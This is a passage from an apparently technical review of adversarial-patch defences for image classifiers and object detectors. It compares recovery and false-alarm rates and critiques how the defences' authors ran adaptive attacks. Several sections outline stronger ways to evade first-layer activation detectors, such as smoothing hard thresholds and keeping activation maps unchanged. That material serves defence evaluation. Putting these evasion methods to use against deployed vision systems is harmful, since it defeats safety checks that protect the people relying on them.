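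The recovery rate is the share of effective attacks after which the defence restores the original prediction. The lost-prediction rate is the share of clean images on which the defence spoils a correct prediction. *Saliuitl* reports both rates for its own method and several others, including NutNet, which covers regions that a network trained on clean images reconstructs poorly. Each cell below gives the recovery rate, then the lost-prediction rate, in per cent. In the fourth column, Themis is configured for a patch half as large as the true limit.

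| Attack | Saliuitl | Themis | Themis, wrong size | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, one square | 88.7 / 0.7 | 92.9 / 0.4 | 86.6 / 0.2 | 90.9 / 6.8 |
| ImageNet, two | 85.4 / 0.6 | 17.9 / 0.5 | 17.4 / 0.7 | 90.9 / 9.2 |
| ImageNet, four | 84.4 / 0.9 | 9.5 / 0.7 | 8.6 / 0.2 | 90.4 / 9.0 |
| ImageNet, triangle | 50.7 / 6.1 | 44.2 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 3.5 | 50.2 / 26.3 |
| CIFAR-10, one square | 97.4 / 0.1 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 79.8 / 0.6 | 96.4 / 0.3 |
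| CIFAR-10, triangle | 85.7 / 0.0 | 45.8 / 1.0 | 45.4 / 0.5 | 63.4 / 2.1 |
| INRIA, one square | 59.1 / 1.5 | 22.7 / 0.0 | 28.8 / 0.0 | 31.8 / 15.2 |
| Pascal VOC, one square | 54.0 / 2.9 | 15.9 / 1.4 | 21.6 / 1.2 | 16.4 / 15.4 |

With one square patch on ImageNet, Themis does better than Saliuitl on both rates. *Saliuitl* points out that this depends on knowing the patch size, and Themis does fall behind when the expected size is halved. But the assumption of a single patch is by far the more serious weakness, because Themis loses 75 points when there is a second patch and only about six when the expected size is halved.

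In object detection, Themis did better with the wrong window size than with the correct one. The correct size is set by the largest patch in the dataset, but patches vary with the size of the object, so a smaller window probably suited more of the images.

NutNet recovers the correct prediction under slightly more square-patch attacks on ImageNet than Saliuitl does, but it loses 7% to 9% of correct predictions on clean images. If recovering a prediction counts as much as losing one, NutNet is better than Saliuitl against single patches only when more than 73% of images carry an effective attack.

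Object Seeker, a defence with a mathematical guarantee, had a higher recovery rate than Saliuitl in the single-patch tests on INRIA (65.2%) and Pascal VOC (64.8%). However, it also reported duplicate objects and objects that were not there. These errors don't affect the recovery rate, but they lower mean average precision, a standard score for object detection. On attacked INRIA images, Saliuitl kept 69% of the normal score and Object Seeker kept 60%.

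*Saliuitl* used the best cut-off for each attack separately, so the figures in its column come from more than one cut-off. A defender who has to choose one cut-off for all kinds of patch may get worse results on some rows.

### Why triangles are hard

Saliuitl recovers only about half of the effective triangular attacks on ImageNet. Its designers suspect the square filters, which may be part of the reason, but the clean images suggest that there is also another cause.

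The lost-prediction rate covers only the clean versions of images on which the attack worked. Although these versions contain no triangle, the rate is higher in the triangle test than in the single-square test, at 6.1% versus 0.7% for Saliuitl and 26.3% versus 6.8% for NutNet. The triangles fooled ResNet-50 on just 8.9% of images, and these were presumably the hardest for it to classify, where covering almost anything can change the label. In some of them the triangle may hide the object, which no repair can recover. The low recovery rate therefore reflects which images are in the test as well as the shape of the patch.

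Saliuitl's cluster features may also fit triangular patches poorly, because the detector learned these features from square patches. *Saliuitl* reports that the version using only the number of important neurons recovered 59.0% of the triangular attacks and lost 8.3% of clean predictions.

### Recovery with ScaleCert

Han and colleagues raised accuracy from 14.0% to 85.8% with ScaleCert. This rise is not a recovery rate in this sense, because the 14.0% includes images that the patch never fooled. Even if all of those images stayed correct, ScaleCert must have recovered at least 71.8 of the 86 points lost, or 83%. That is a little below Saliuitl's 88.7% for one square, but the patches covered 5% of the image instead of 2%. Han and colleagues report no lost-prediction rate for this experiment.

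### When attacks are rare

SpaNN's accuracy of about 97% on ImageNet would be consistent with a detection rate of 97% and a false alarm rate of 3%. If one image in 10,000 carries a patch, a million images include 100 attacked ones, and a detector with these rates flags 97 of them. It also flags 29,997 of the 999,900 clean images, so only about 0.3% of its 30,094 alarms are real.

At the same detection rate, half of the alarms would be real only if the false alarm rate were about 0.01%, or one clean image in 10,000. An accuracy figure does not show how many patches the detector would miss at that strict a cut-off. Small test sets cannot measure a rate this low. At 0.01%, the ImageNet test would produce three or four false alarms, and the 288 clean INRIA photographs would almost certainly produce none.

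Recovery faces the same problem. If one image in 10,000 carries an effective single patch, Saliuitl at its ImageNet setting would undo 0.89 attacks and spoil 71 correct predictions per 10,000 images. On CIFAR-10 it would spoil about eight. *Saliuitl* argues that a low lost-prediction rate is extremely important because most inputs will be clean. A stricter cut-off would help, but the setting with the best trade-off on a balanced test is a poor guide to the right one for ordinary use.

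Test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images remain common. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which covers models that process images and text, also uses one. But it sets the cut-off beforehand, aiming for false alarms on 2% of clean images, which is closer to what a defender can do.

A detector's false alarm rate may not be the same on other photographs as on a benchmark. A detector for altered deepfakes in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) had a false alarm rate below 0.5% on its benchmark. On 24,404 images representing real use, the rate was 6.7% for those with the highest JPEG quality and 87.2% for those with the lowest, because compression left traces similar to those the detector was designed to find.

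That detector does not look for patches, but first-layer activations also depend on fine texture, which compression alters. The patch benchmarks add no harmless stickers or posters to their clean images, so they do not measure how often a detector would flag one as an attack.

### Detectors that use other signals

Some recent defences work directly on the pixels. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into overlapping 50-pixel windows and computes the mutual information between each window and its neighbours, a measure of how well the pixel values in one can be predicted from those in the other. It is unusually high where a patch lies. PatchBlock uses an outlier-detection algorithm to find the most anomalous windows and compresses them, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, which weakens the patch.

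Against the universal patch of Brown and colleagues, PatchBlock raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. Against *LaVAN* patches, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 72.3%. The method also works without a convolutional network, and raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0% to 77.9%. It takes about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop's CPU, four times as long as ResNet-50 takes on the GPU.

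Chattopadhyay and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates, so these results cannot be compared directly with SpaNN's. PatchBlock marks a fixed share of windows as suspicious in every image, clean or not, and does not output a decision on whether an attack is present.

The comparison with other defences lists 59.6% for Yu and colleagues' feature clipping. Yu and colleagues obtained almost the same figure against patches optimised with knowledge of the clipping step, a harder test than a standard patch. The results for detecting people also need caution, because the test may have been very small. Performance on INRIA rose from 14.28% to 92.86%, which correspond to 2/14 and 13/14.

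Detectors can also use deep features. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, took features from VGG16 or a vision transformer and trained simple classifiers to separate clean images from patched ones. They applied ten published patches to photographs from ImageNet and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. When the training and test photographs carried the same patch, the best combination of features and classifier was 99.0% accurate on ImageNet and 99.3% on COCO.

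Kumar and Agarwal then trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. The best average accuracy fell to 76.9% on ImageNet and 79.9% on COCO, and random noise in the test photographs lowered it by another five or six points. Transformer features worked best for unfamiliar patches, although VGG16 features had worked best for familiar ones. With VGG16 features and the classifier that performed best on unfamiliar patches, average accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the training patch. They warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches can give "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict what future patches will look like.

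Their drop of about 20 points is much larger than SpaNN's 6 to 11 in object detection. The comparison is rough because the datasets, patches and victim models all differ, but it fits the idea that first-layer maps depend less on a patch's design than deep features do. A first-layer map records how strongly an area activates the filters rather than what the area depicts.

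## Adaptive attacks run by the detectors' own authors

An attacker who knows about the detector has a reason to keep first-layer activations low, which the makers of the benchmark patches did not. The papers on ScaleCert, Themis, Z-Mask, SpaNN and Saliuitl all report tests against such an attacker. In the ScaleCert, Z-Mask, SpaNN and Saliuitl tests, patches lost much of their effect on the victim model as they became harder to detect. How strongly these results support the detectors depends on how good the attacks were.

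### What each attack optimises

All of these attacks add a penalty for being visible to the detector, but they measure visibility differently.

Han and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with another targeted patch. Their loss for ScaleCert is

−log Pr(y′ | x′) + α · Σ (w_0 ∗ x′),

where w_0 stands for the weights of the first layer. The second term adds up the layer's output, and its purpose is to reduce the activation under the patch. The detector in this test is much simpler than the full ScaleCert procedure. It slides a window over the activation map and reports a patch wherever important neurons fill more than 90% of the window. It doesn't cover anything or check whether the label changes.

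For SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues put the detector's own score into the loss:

(1 − γ) · L(z) + γ · E[SpaNN(x′)].

L(z) is the ordinary attack loss for patch z, and SpaNN(x′) is the detection score between 0 and 1. The patch measures 300×300 pixels and hides people from YOLOv2 by lowering its objectness score, the model's confidence that a box contains any object. The researchers optimised 35 patches, five at each of seven stealth weights, and tested them on the INRIA photographs.

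*Saliuitl* repeats this experiment with its own detector, the same seven weights and five new patches for each. It also measures recovery.

Rossolini and colleagues attacked Z-Mask in two ways, using a segmentation network called DDRNet and street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. Their Mask-Attack minimises

s · (−BCE(M̃, M̄)) + (1 − s) · (attack loss),

where s is the stealth weight, M̃ is Z-Mask's soft mask and M̄ is the true outline of the patch. BCE is a cross-entropy that grows as the mask gets worse, so the attacker gains if Z-Mask leaves the patch uncovered or covers something else. The Flag-Attack replaces the mask term with one that pushes the detection score d below the alarm threshold λ_0.

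| Detector | Victim model and task | What the added term targets | Stealth weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCert's density rule | ResNet-50, classification | Total first-layer activation | 0 to 0.01 |
| SpaNN | YOLOv2, object detection | Detection score | 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.95 |
| Saliuitl | YOLOv2, object detection | Detection score | The same seven |
| Z-Mask | DDRNet, segmentation | Mask or detection score | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 |

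The designers of Themis ran a narrower test. According to *Saliuitl*, they let the attacker target only the features that the defence uses to locate patches, as did the designers of Jedi, the entropy-based defence. Such an attacker can try to make the patch look less suspicious at the locating stage but does not optimise against the final decision.

### The reported trade-off

When Han and colleagues raised α from 0 to 0.01, the detection rate fell to 82.1% and the attack success rate fell to 7.9%. They conclude that an attacker cannot keep both a high success rate and low visibility in the first layer.

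SpaNN also detected fewer patches as the stealth weight rose, but the patches' effectiveness against YOLOv2 fell faster than the detection rate. By comparison, a published patch of the same type that was not optimised to evade detection was effective on 81% of the INRIA test photographs. In *Saliuitl*'s version of the test, detection, recovery and attack effectiveness all fell.

To test Z-Mask, Rossolini and colleagues measured damage by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true areas averaged over classes, which they calculated outside the patch. DDRNet scored 0.778 on clean images. The largest standard patch lowered this to 0.532 without a defence and to 0.691 with Z-Mask. Neither adaptive attack did more damage to the defended model than the standard patches had. The mIoU was highest at the stealth weights where Z-Mask detected no patches, so the patches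 it missed were nearly harmless.

The same group also tested detection on the patches they had optimised for low over-activation. Z-Mask separated these from clean images better than two older detectors that sum the activations of a single layer. All three detectors had caught every standard patch, so they differed only when the attacker accepted a less effective patch to reduce its activations.

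The designers' explanation for the trade-off is that a small patch needs strong activations to change the output. If that is true, every attacker faces the trade-off. But the experiments show only that these attacks failed to find a patch that was both effective and hard to detect. A better attack might find one, and a single such patch would refute the general claim.

### Fooled and unflagged at once

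Suppose S is the share of patched images that fool the victim model, and D is the share that the detector flags. The attacker cares about J, the share that fool the model and escape the detector. S and D do not determine J, but they limit it:

max(0, S − D) ≤ J ≤ min(S, 1 − D).

The upper limit holds because an image counts towards J only if it fools the classifier and is not flagged. The lower limit holds because the detector flags a share D of the images, so the fooling images it catches can make up at most a share D of all the images.

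For ScaleCert at α = 0.01, S is 7.9%, so J is at most 7.9%. This limit does not depend on the detection rate, which is useful because Han and colleagues define that rate unusually. They count the detector as correct when it finds the patch in a patched image or finds nothing in a clean one, so the 82.1% reflects both missed patches and false alarms.

If the whole 17.9% error came from missed patches in a test without clean images, and whether the detector missed a patch was unrelated to whether the attack succeeded, J would be about 1.4%. It could be lower, or as high as 7.9%. The 7.9% limit covers only the kind of success that the researchers counted. If they counted only images that received the target label, images that received other wrong labels would add to it.

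However, an attacker can choose a smaller α, where the 7.9% limit does not apply. The paper gives the values in between only as a curve. If the detection rate fell steadily, the detector was wrong on at most 17.9% of the test images at every α in the range. J would then be at most 17.9% if all the test images were patched. If half were clean and caused no false alarms, the detector could have missed up to 35.8% of the patched ones, and J could be that high. The best stealth weight for an attacker may well lie in this middle range, where the patch still has some strength.

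Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue that SpaNN is robust because attack effectiveness falls faster than the detection rate. This comparison can mislead because J can rise even when that is true. In a hypothetical example, a standard patch fools the model on 80% of images and the detector flags 98%, so J is at most 2%. An adapted patch fools the model on 40% and the detector flags 80%, so J can be as high as 20%. Effectiveness has fallen by 40 percentage points and detection by only 18, but the upper bound on J is ten times higher.

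The paper plots S and D but not J. In the benchmark, SpaNN was about as accurate on ineffective patches as on effective ones. If the same is true of adapted patches, J is close to S · (1 − D), which is 8% in the invented example and 1.6% for the standard patch, so the attacker's result would still improve fivefold.

Z-Mask's test comes closest to measuring the right quantity, because it reports the model's mIoU with the defence running. A patch that Z-Mask misses lowers that score in proportion to the harm it does. But the score is an average over a set of street scenes, so severe errors on a few images could have little effect on it.

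An attack on Saliuitl succeeds if the final answer is still wrong after any repair. The recovery rate R counts only effective attacks, so the share of images with a wrong final answer is S · (1 − R), where S is the share of images on which the attack is effective. The naturalistic benchmark patch left 9.4% of the INRIA photographs with a wrong answer, although it was not designed to evade Saliuitl.

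A stronger standard patch could do even better. *Saliuitl* reports in its supplement recovery rates between 59% and 65% for three patches on INRIA. If Saliuitl recovered a similar share of attacks by the patch that is effective on 81% of photographs, the attack would still succeed on about 30% of all photographs. An attacker with that patch would have little need to hide from the detector, so the loss of effect that comes with hiding would matter little.

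### Patches adapted to SpaNN and tested on other detectors

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also ran the SpaNN-adapted patches through the detectors in their comparison. Themis and Jedi had much lower detection rates than their designers had reported in their own adaptive tests, even though the patches had not been optimised against either detector. Those earlier tests seem to have underestimated what an attacker could do.

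Part of the fall in detection rates may not come from evasion, though. The rates include patches that failed to fool YOLOv2, which both detectors tend to miss, and more patches fail as the stealth weight rises. This would explain less of Themis's decline than of Jedi's, because Themis still reached 81.8% accuracy on the ineffective single patches in the INRIA benchmark, while Jedi reached only 50.9%.

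Object Seeker, a certified defence that hides one half of the image at a time, also detected fewer of the adapted patches, even though its masks do not depend on the patch's appearance. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute this to the fact that its detection relies on how effective the attack is. The same reasoning applies to Jedi and, to some extent, to Themis.

NAPGuard's detection rate held for most stealth weights but fell sharply at γ = 0.95, further than SpaNN's did. Because NAPGuard does not use the victim model's output, the drop must come from a change in the patch's appearance. Patches at that weight had also lost much of their effect, so the drop is of limited use to the attacker.

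*Saliuitl*'s test of other defences avoids most of this confusion, because a recovery rate leaves out ineffective attacks. Patches adapted to Saliuitl lowered the recovery rates of most other defences, including NutNet and PAD; Object Seeker was the exception. NutNet and PAD are both meant to work against any kind of patch, and PAD does so by covering regions that differ in content and texture from the rest of the picture. These results are better evidence that a patch adapted to one defence can also be harder for others to handle.

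Recovery rates at high stealth weights may be based on very few images. For example, if a patch is effective on 5% of the 288 test photographs, the rate is calculated from only 14 photographs, and each one changes it by seven percentage points.

### The penalty in the ScaleCert test

Among these adaptive tests on image classifiers, only the ScaleCert experiment has published figures for both detection and attack success. Its penalty matches the detector poorly because it measures total activation, whereas the detector searches for dense groups of important neurons.

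As printed, the penalty adds up the filters' outputs before the rectifier. Convolution is linear, so the total is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Away from the patch's edge, a pixel's weight depends only on its colour channel and on whether its row and column numbers are odd or even, because ResNet-50's first-layer filters move two pixels at a time. The three channels and four odd-even combinations give 12 weights, which are the same for every patch.

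The penalty therefore pushes all patches towards the same repeating 2×2 pattern, in which each value is 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its weight. With a large enough α, the patch becomes that pattern, which is unrelated to the target class. The push towards this pattern may cause some of the fall in attack success. That part of the fall would provide little evidence about whether an effective patch needs strong first-layer activations.

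A low total doesn't guarantee a low density of important neurons either. Large positive and negative values cancel in the sum, so a patch can have a low total and still produce many of the strongest positions in the map.

An attacker who knows the 90% rule can evade the detector much more easily than by lowering the total. In a window of 13 × 13 = 169 positions, the detector needs at least 153 important neurons to report a patch, so pushing 17 positions below the cut-off is enough to escape, with perhaps a few more to deal with overlapping windows. The other positions can stay as active as the attack requires. A penalty on the density in each window would test this directly, and it would probably weaken the patch less than lowering the total would.

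Such an attack would matter less against SpaNN, which has no density rule. There the attacker would do better to limit the peaks. One suitable penalty is

Σ max(0, M(i, j) − m)²,

summed over the positions that the patch affects, where m is the largest value in the clean image's activation map. It costs nothing while the patch stays below m and grows quickly above it. The patch could then no longer raise the map's maximum, which appears to be the source of much of SpaNN's signal.

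### Getting a gradient through thresholds and clusters

The binary maps and DBSCAN clusters in SpaNN and Saliuitl give an attacker no useful gradient.

The earlier 12×12 toy map shows why. The patch has the value 20, and the brightest other block has the value 10. If the attacker lowers the patch to 19.9, all the cut-offs fall slightly, but no position changes between 0 and 1 in any of the 20 binary maps, so the counts, clusters, distances and score stay the same. The maps first change when the patch reaches about 18.2, where the cut-off for β = 0.55 drops to 10 and the block with that value becomes important. The gradient is therefore zero at 20, even though a larger change would alter the score.

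A defence can look robust because its gradients don't help attacks find patches that defeat it, even though such patches exist. This is called gradient masking.

The standard remedy is to replace each hard step with a smooth one. For the binary map, the attacker can use

B̃(i, j) = sigmoid( (M(i, j) − β · max(M)) / T ),

where T sets how gradual the step is. In the toy map at β = 0.55, the cut-off is 11 and the block with the value 10 is unimportant. With T = 1, its smooth value is 0.269. Lowering the patch from 20 to 19.9 raises this to 0.280, so the attacker can now see which way to go. If T is too small, the smooth step is almost as flat as the hard one. If T is too large, the smooth count no longer resembles the real one.

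Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe a general form of this remedy in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The attacker runs the real defence to calculate its output and uses a smooth approximation only to calculate the gradient. The optimisation therefore uses the detector's true score, and the approximate gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction.

DBSCAN is harder to approximate than a threshold, but an attacker may not need to approximate it. The number of important neurons alone carries most of the useful information in Saliuitl's detector, so a smooth version of that count could supply most of the gradient direction. An attacker could also train a small network to predict the detection score from the activation map, then use that network's gradient. An attacker can also estimate the gradient by making small changes to the patch and observing the score,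 but this is slow. Changing the 270,000 values of a 300×300-pixel colour patch one at a time would take 270,000 extra evaluations per step.

Neither the paper by Byrd Victorica and colleagues nor *Saliuitl*, including its supplement, explains how the adaptive attack obtained a gradient from the detector. The DBSCAN implementation in scikit-learn provides no gradients, so the researchers may have used a smooth approximation without describing it. Both papers have public code, which may show how they did it.

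If no gradient came through, the attack reduced to the ordinary one with its gradient multiplied by 1 − γ, which is a twentieth at γ = 0.95. With a fixed number of steps proportional to the gradient, the patch would be less fully optimised, so it would fool YOLOv2 less often and might also activate the first layer less strongly. This would look like a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness, even though the attacker had never used the detector. With an optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size to the gradient, the stealth weight γ would make little difference.

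The reported curves change with the stealth weight, so the patches differed in some way. Optimising the same patches with the factor 1 − γ but without the detector's score could separate the explanations. If the curves came out the same, the score had contributed nothing.

ScaleCert's penalty is smooth, so its test does not have this problem. Rossolini and colleagues built Z-Mask with soft thresholds partly so that they could attack it through its gradients, which makes their test more convincing on this point. But soft thresholds can still be nearly flat for large inputs. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and less than 0.0002 at 5, so a heavily over-activated area may provide almost no gradient until its activation has fallen.

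### Leaving the activation map unchanged

An attacker can avoid the thresholds and clusters altogether. SpaNN's score depends on the image only through the activation map M. If the patched image has the same map as the clean one, all the binary maps are the same, and so is the score. The attacker can therefore replace the detector's score with the smooth penalty

Σ (M(x′) − M(x))²,

which needs no gradient from DBSCAN or from SpaNN's small network.

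If a detector sums the raw filter outputs, an attacker can change the patch in many ways without changing M. A 32×32-pixel patch has 3,072 colour values and affects at most 361 positions of ResNet-50's first-layer map. Keeping M unchanged at those positions imposes at most 361 linear equations, which leaves at least 2,711 independent ways to change the patch. The individual filters can still respond strongly, as long as their responses cancel in the sum.

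Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far the attacker can go in these directions. It is not known whether such a patch could fool ResNet-50, and none of the designers tried one in their adaptive tests. Saliuitl is less exposed because it takes its map after the rectifier and max pooling, where positive and negative responses no longer cancel in this way. The attacker could still try to minimise the same penalty, but would not be guaranteed as many free directions.

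### A plus sign in Saliuitl's objective

*Saliuitl* prints the attacker's goal as finding the patch that maximises

E[ (1 − γ) · log Pr(h(x′) ∈ t(x)) + γ · AD(x′) ],

where h is the victim model, t(x) is the set of outputs the attacker would accept, and AD(x′) is the detection score. Read literally, this rewards a patch for being detected. The second term should have a minus sign, as it would if one rewrote SpaNN's loss as something to maximise.

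The sign error is probably only in the printed formula. The text describes γ as the weight of stealthiness, and the detection rate fell when γ rose, whereas rewarding detection should have kept it high. But this inference assumes that the detector's score influenced the patches. If the score's gradient was zero, the sign had no effect and something else caused the fall. The formula and the missing account of the gradients leave it unclear what the experiment optimised, but the code that produced the patches would resolve this.

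### Attackers that the tests leave out

Byrd Victorica and colleagues ran no adaptive attacks on image classifiers for either SpaNN or Saliuitl. An attacker may well do better against classifiers. The object-detection patch has to keep the detector's score low on average over many photographs, but a classification patch can be made for a single image, so the attacker can calculate that image's clean activation map and fit the patch to it. Classification patches are also more effective to begin with, succeeding about 90% of the time on ImageNet when the attacker ignores the detector.

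The choice of patch in the object-detection test also favoured SpaNN. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained the detector on patches made by the same method that they then adapted to evade it. SpaNN had more trouble detecting the more natural-looking patch, so an adaptive attack that started from that patch would have needed less change to evade detection.

Averages over five patches also understate the threat, because an attacker can make many patches, test them on a copy of the detector and use only the best. If four patches each achieve a joint success rate of 1% and the fifth achieves 16%, the average is 4%, but the attacker will use the fifth. The published error bars of one standard deviation give a rough idea of how good the best of the five patches could be, because none of five values can lie more than two standard deviations above their mean. However, the error bars describe detection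 and effectiveness separately, so they would not reveal a patch that is unusually good on both measures.

The stealth weights also leave gaps, and the best compromise could lie in one of them. At γ = 0.1 the attack loss has nine times the weight of the detection score, at 0.5 they have equal weight, and at 0.95 the detection score has 19 times the weight. For patches made for single images, the attacker can also try every stealth weight on each image and keep whichever patch works. If each of seven weights succeeded on a different 3% of images, the attacker would succeed on 21%, although no point on the curve would be above 3%.

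The detection rates also need a false alarm rate, because a cut-off that flags many clean photographs will catch more adapted patches. Byrd Victorica and colleagues leave it out of the adaptive results because a patch cannot change what the detector does on clean images. If the adaptive test in *Saliuitl* used the best cut-off for each attack, as its other tests did, the defender adjusted the detector after seeing the attack.

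The adaptive tests also do not show whether 20 thresholds are harder to evade than one. Byrd Victorica and colleagues would have to run the same attack against a version of SpaNN with a single threshold to find out.

*Saliuitl* assumes an attacker with complete knowledge of the method, but the attack's objective includes only the detection stage. The attacker could instead accept being detected and try to make the repair fail. The objective would then reward a wrong answer on both the original and the repaired image. The attacker might achieve this by concentrating the strong activations in one part of the patch and keeping the rest weak, so that Saliuitl covers the active part first. In classification, the repair stops at the first changed label, so the part of the patch left uncovered would need to produce a different wrong label.

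## Attacks and comparisons by other researchers

Researchers have tested other people's defences against adversarial images since at least 2017. Most of these tests did not include a detector that reads first-layer activations, so they apply to SpaNN and similar detectors mainly by analogy.

### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers on ordinary whole-image adversarial examples, not patches. Six of the detectors did much worse than expected even when the attacker did not know about them. With full knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten. Five made attacks no harder, three made them slightly harder, and two helped only on simple datasets.

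Two of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested use convolutional activations. One, by Metzen and colleagues, attached a second neural network to the output of an early block of the classifier. It caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with false alarms on 28% of clean images. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade it completely. This increased the average size of the change to the image by 34%, but people still could not see the change.

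The other, by Li and Li, used a chain of simple classifiers, one for each convolutional layer, and accepted an image only if every classifier did. Its first stage used statistics of the first-layer activations, not the positions of the strongest ones. Li and Li had reported that this stage caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without false alarms. With the stronger attack on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner measured a detection rate of 56% and a false alarm rate of 40%, which is not much better than guessing.

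The success of these attacks depended heavily on the attacker's objective. The SpaNN and Saliuitl papers added the detection score to the attack loss with a fixed weight. This keeps pushing the score down even when it is already below the alarm cut-off, which wastes some of the patch's capacity. Against Metzen's detector, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, which scores highest only when the detector raises the alarm. The same approach failed against a detector that makes random changes to the network. That detector still caught 60% of the attacks, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. With a different objective, their attack succeeded 98% of the time.

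They also traced one detector's success to a quirk of its test data. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the border pixels are almost always zero, and standard attacks changed them. The detector was detecting this difference, which disappeared on CIFAR-10. Activation concentration could have a similar weakness if it is only a by-product of how people usually optimise patches.

The comparison with patches has limits. Carlini and Wagner's attacker could evade detection by making a slightly larger change spread over the whole image. A patch attacker can already change pixels by any amount, but only within a fixed area, so evading detection requires either a less effective patch or a larger one.

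### Two early patch defences

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked two defences made specifically for patches. Digital watermarking looks for dense areas where the classification loss is very sensitive to the pixels, and covers them. Local gradient smoothing looks for areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, and weakens them:

x̂ = x ⊙ (1 − λ · g(x)),

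where g(x) measures the local differences and λ sets the strength of the smoothing.

Chiang and colleagues used the same ImageNet classifiers as earlier work and let the attacker place patches only in the corners. They first attacked the classifier while ignoring the defence, and mostly reproduced the accuracies its designers had reported. They then included the defence in the optimisation. The table gives the defended classifier's accuracy under attack, by patch size in pixels.

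| Defence | Attack accounts for the defence? | 42×42 | 52×52 | 60×60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local gradient smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

The result for local gradient smoothing is especially relevant to first-layer detectors. This defence uses the difference between neighbouring pixels, which a simple edge filter also computes, so in effect it uses a small, hand-made first layer. Its designers had claimed that it resisted attacks that use smooth approximations. Its hard threshold provides no gradient, but the smoothing step provided enough for the attack to work.

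Local gradient smoothing only weakens a suspicious area, while Themis and Saliuitl cover it completely, so a patch they find is less likely to still work.

### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020, most designers were running adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined whether those tests were good enough. They chose 13 defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, none of them designed for patches. Nearly all had passed an adaptive test by their designers. For each defence, they studied the paper and code, worked out why the original attack might have failed, and built a new attack using only known techniques. The new attacks circumvented all 13 defences.

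One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are in the top k and make the network's output jump, so the gradient at one image is a poor guide to the output for similar images. Combined with training on adversarial images, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over many slightly altered copies of each image. ScaleCert similarly keeps only the strongest first-layer positions, and the binary maps and clusters in SpaNN and Saliuitl also change in jumps.

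Another defence flagged images whose class scores changed unusually when it added random noise. Its designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues made adversarial images whose class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, and refined them to withstand the noise. These images always fooled the classifier, and the detector flagged none of them. The equivalent attack on a first-layer detector would be a patch that leaves the activation map unchanged, which none of the designers tried to make.

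Some defences were only partly broken. Tramèr and colleagues expected one set of detectors, trained on adversarial images, to resist their attacks because the designers "seemed to have done everything right". The designers' own attack was inefficient because it also tried to raise the scores of detectors that did not affect the decision. A more direct attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another, with false alarms on 5% of clean images. Tramèr and colleagues stress that no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences and that the underlying ideas may still have merit.

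### A common test for object detectors

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 patch defences under one protocol. They used 13 attack methods against 11 object detectors to make 94 patches, and pasted each into 1,000 images from the INRIA Person and COCO datasets. Their main measure was average precision for detecting people, a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

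Z-Mask, which combines shallow and deep layers, was the only defence in the comparison that reads the victim model's internal activations. Patches that hide people lowered average precision from 92.7 on clean images to 30.7, averaged over all the detectors. Z-Mask raised it to 56.7, the second-lowest result among the nine defences without mathematical guarantees. NutNet reached 76.5, PAD 76.1 and NAPGuard 75.9. Z-Mask's results ranged from 77.3 on YOLOv3 to 30.7 on DDETR, which uses a transformer. Rossolini and colleagues had to choose suitable layers for each model, so a poor choice may explain part of this range.

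Z-Mask coped well with several patches, as expected from its design. In a test on YOLOv3, average precision with Z-Mask fell from 77.5 with one patch to 71.3 with three. Without a defence, precision fell by almost as much, from 32.2 to 27.1.

The adaptive attacks easily defeated SAC, a defence that trains a network to outline patches, but PAD resisted them well. Zheng and colleagues also call Z-Mask and Jedi "relatively robust". They argue that strong activations and high entropy are general properties of patches, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. The designers of first-layer detectors give the same explanation.

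The benchmark in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet with adaptive attacks created by each defense's own designers, according to its supplement. The Z-Mask result therefore shows that the designers' attack also fails when other researchers run it, but not that a new attack would fail.

Zheng and colleagues designed a new attack against PAD, but they could not obtain gradients through its large segmentation model, so they made patches that resembled their surroundings instead. PAD may have withstood this indirect attack because it is robust or because the attack was weak. PAD takes about half a minute per image. With printed patches, it often mistook people for patches and did worse than many of the other defences.

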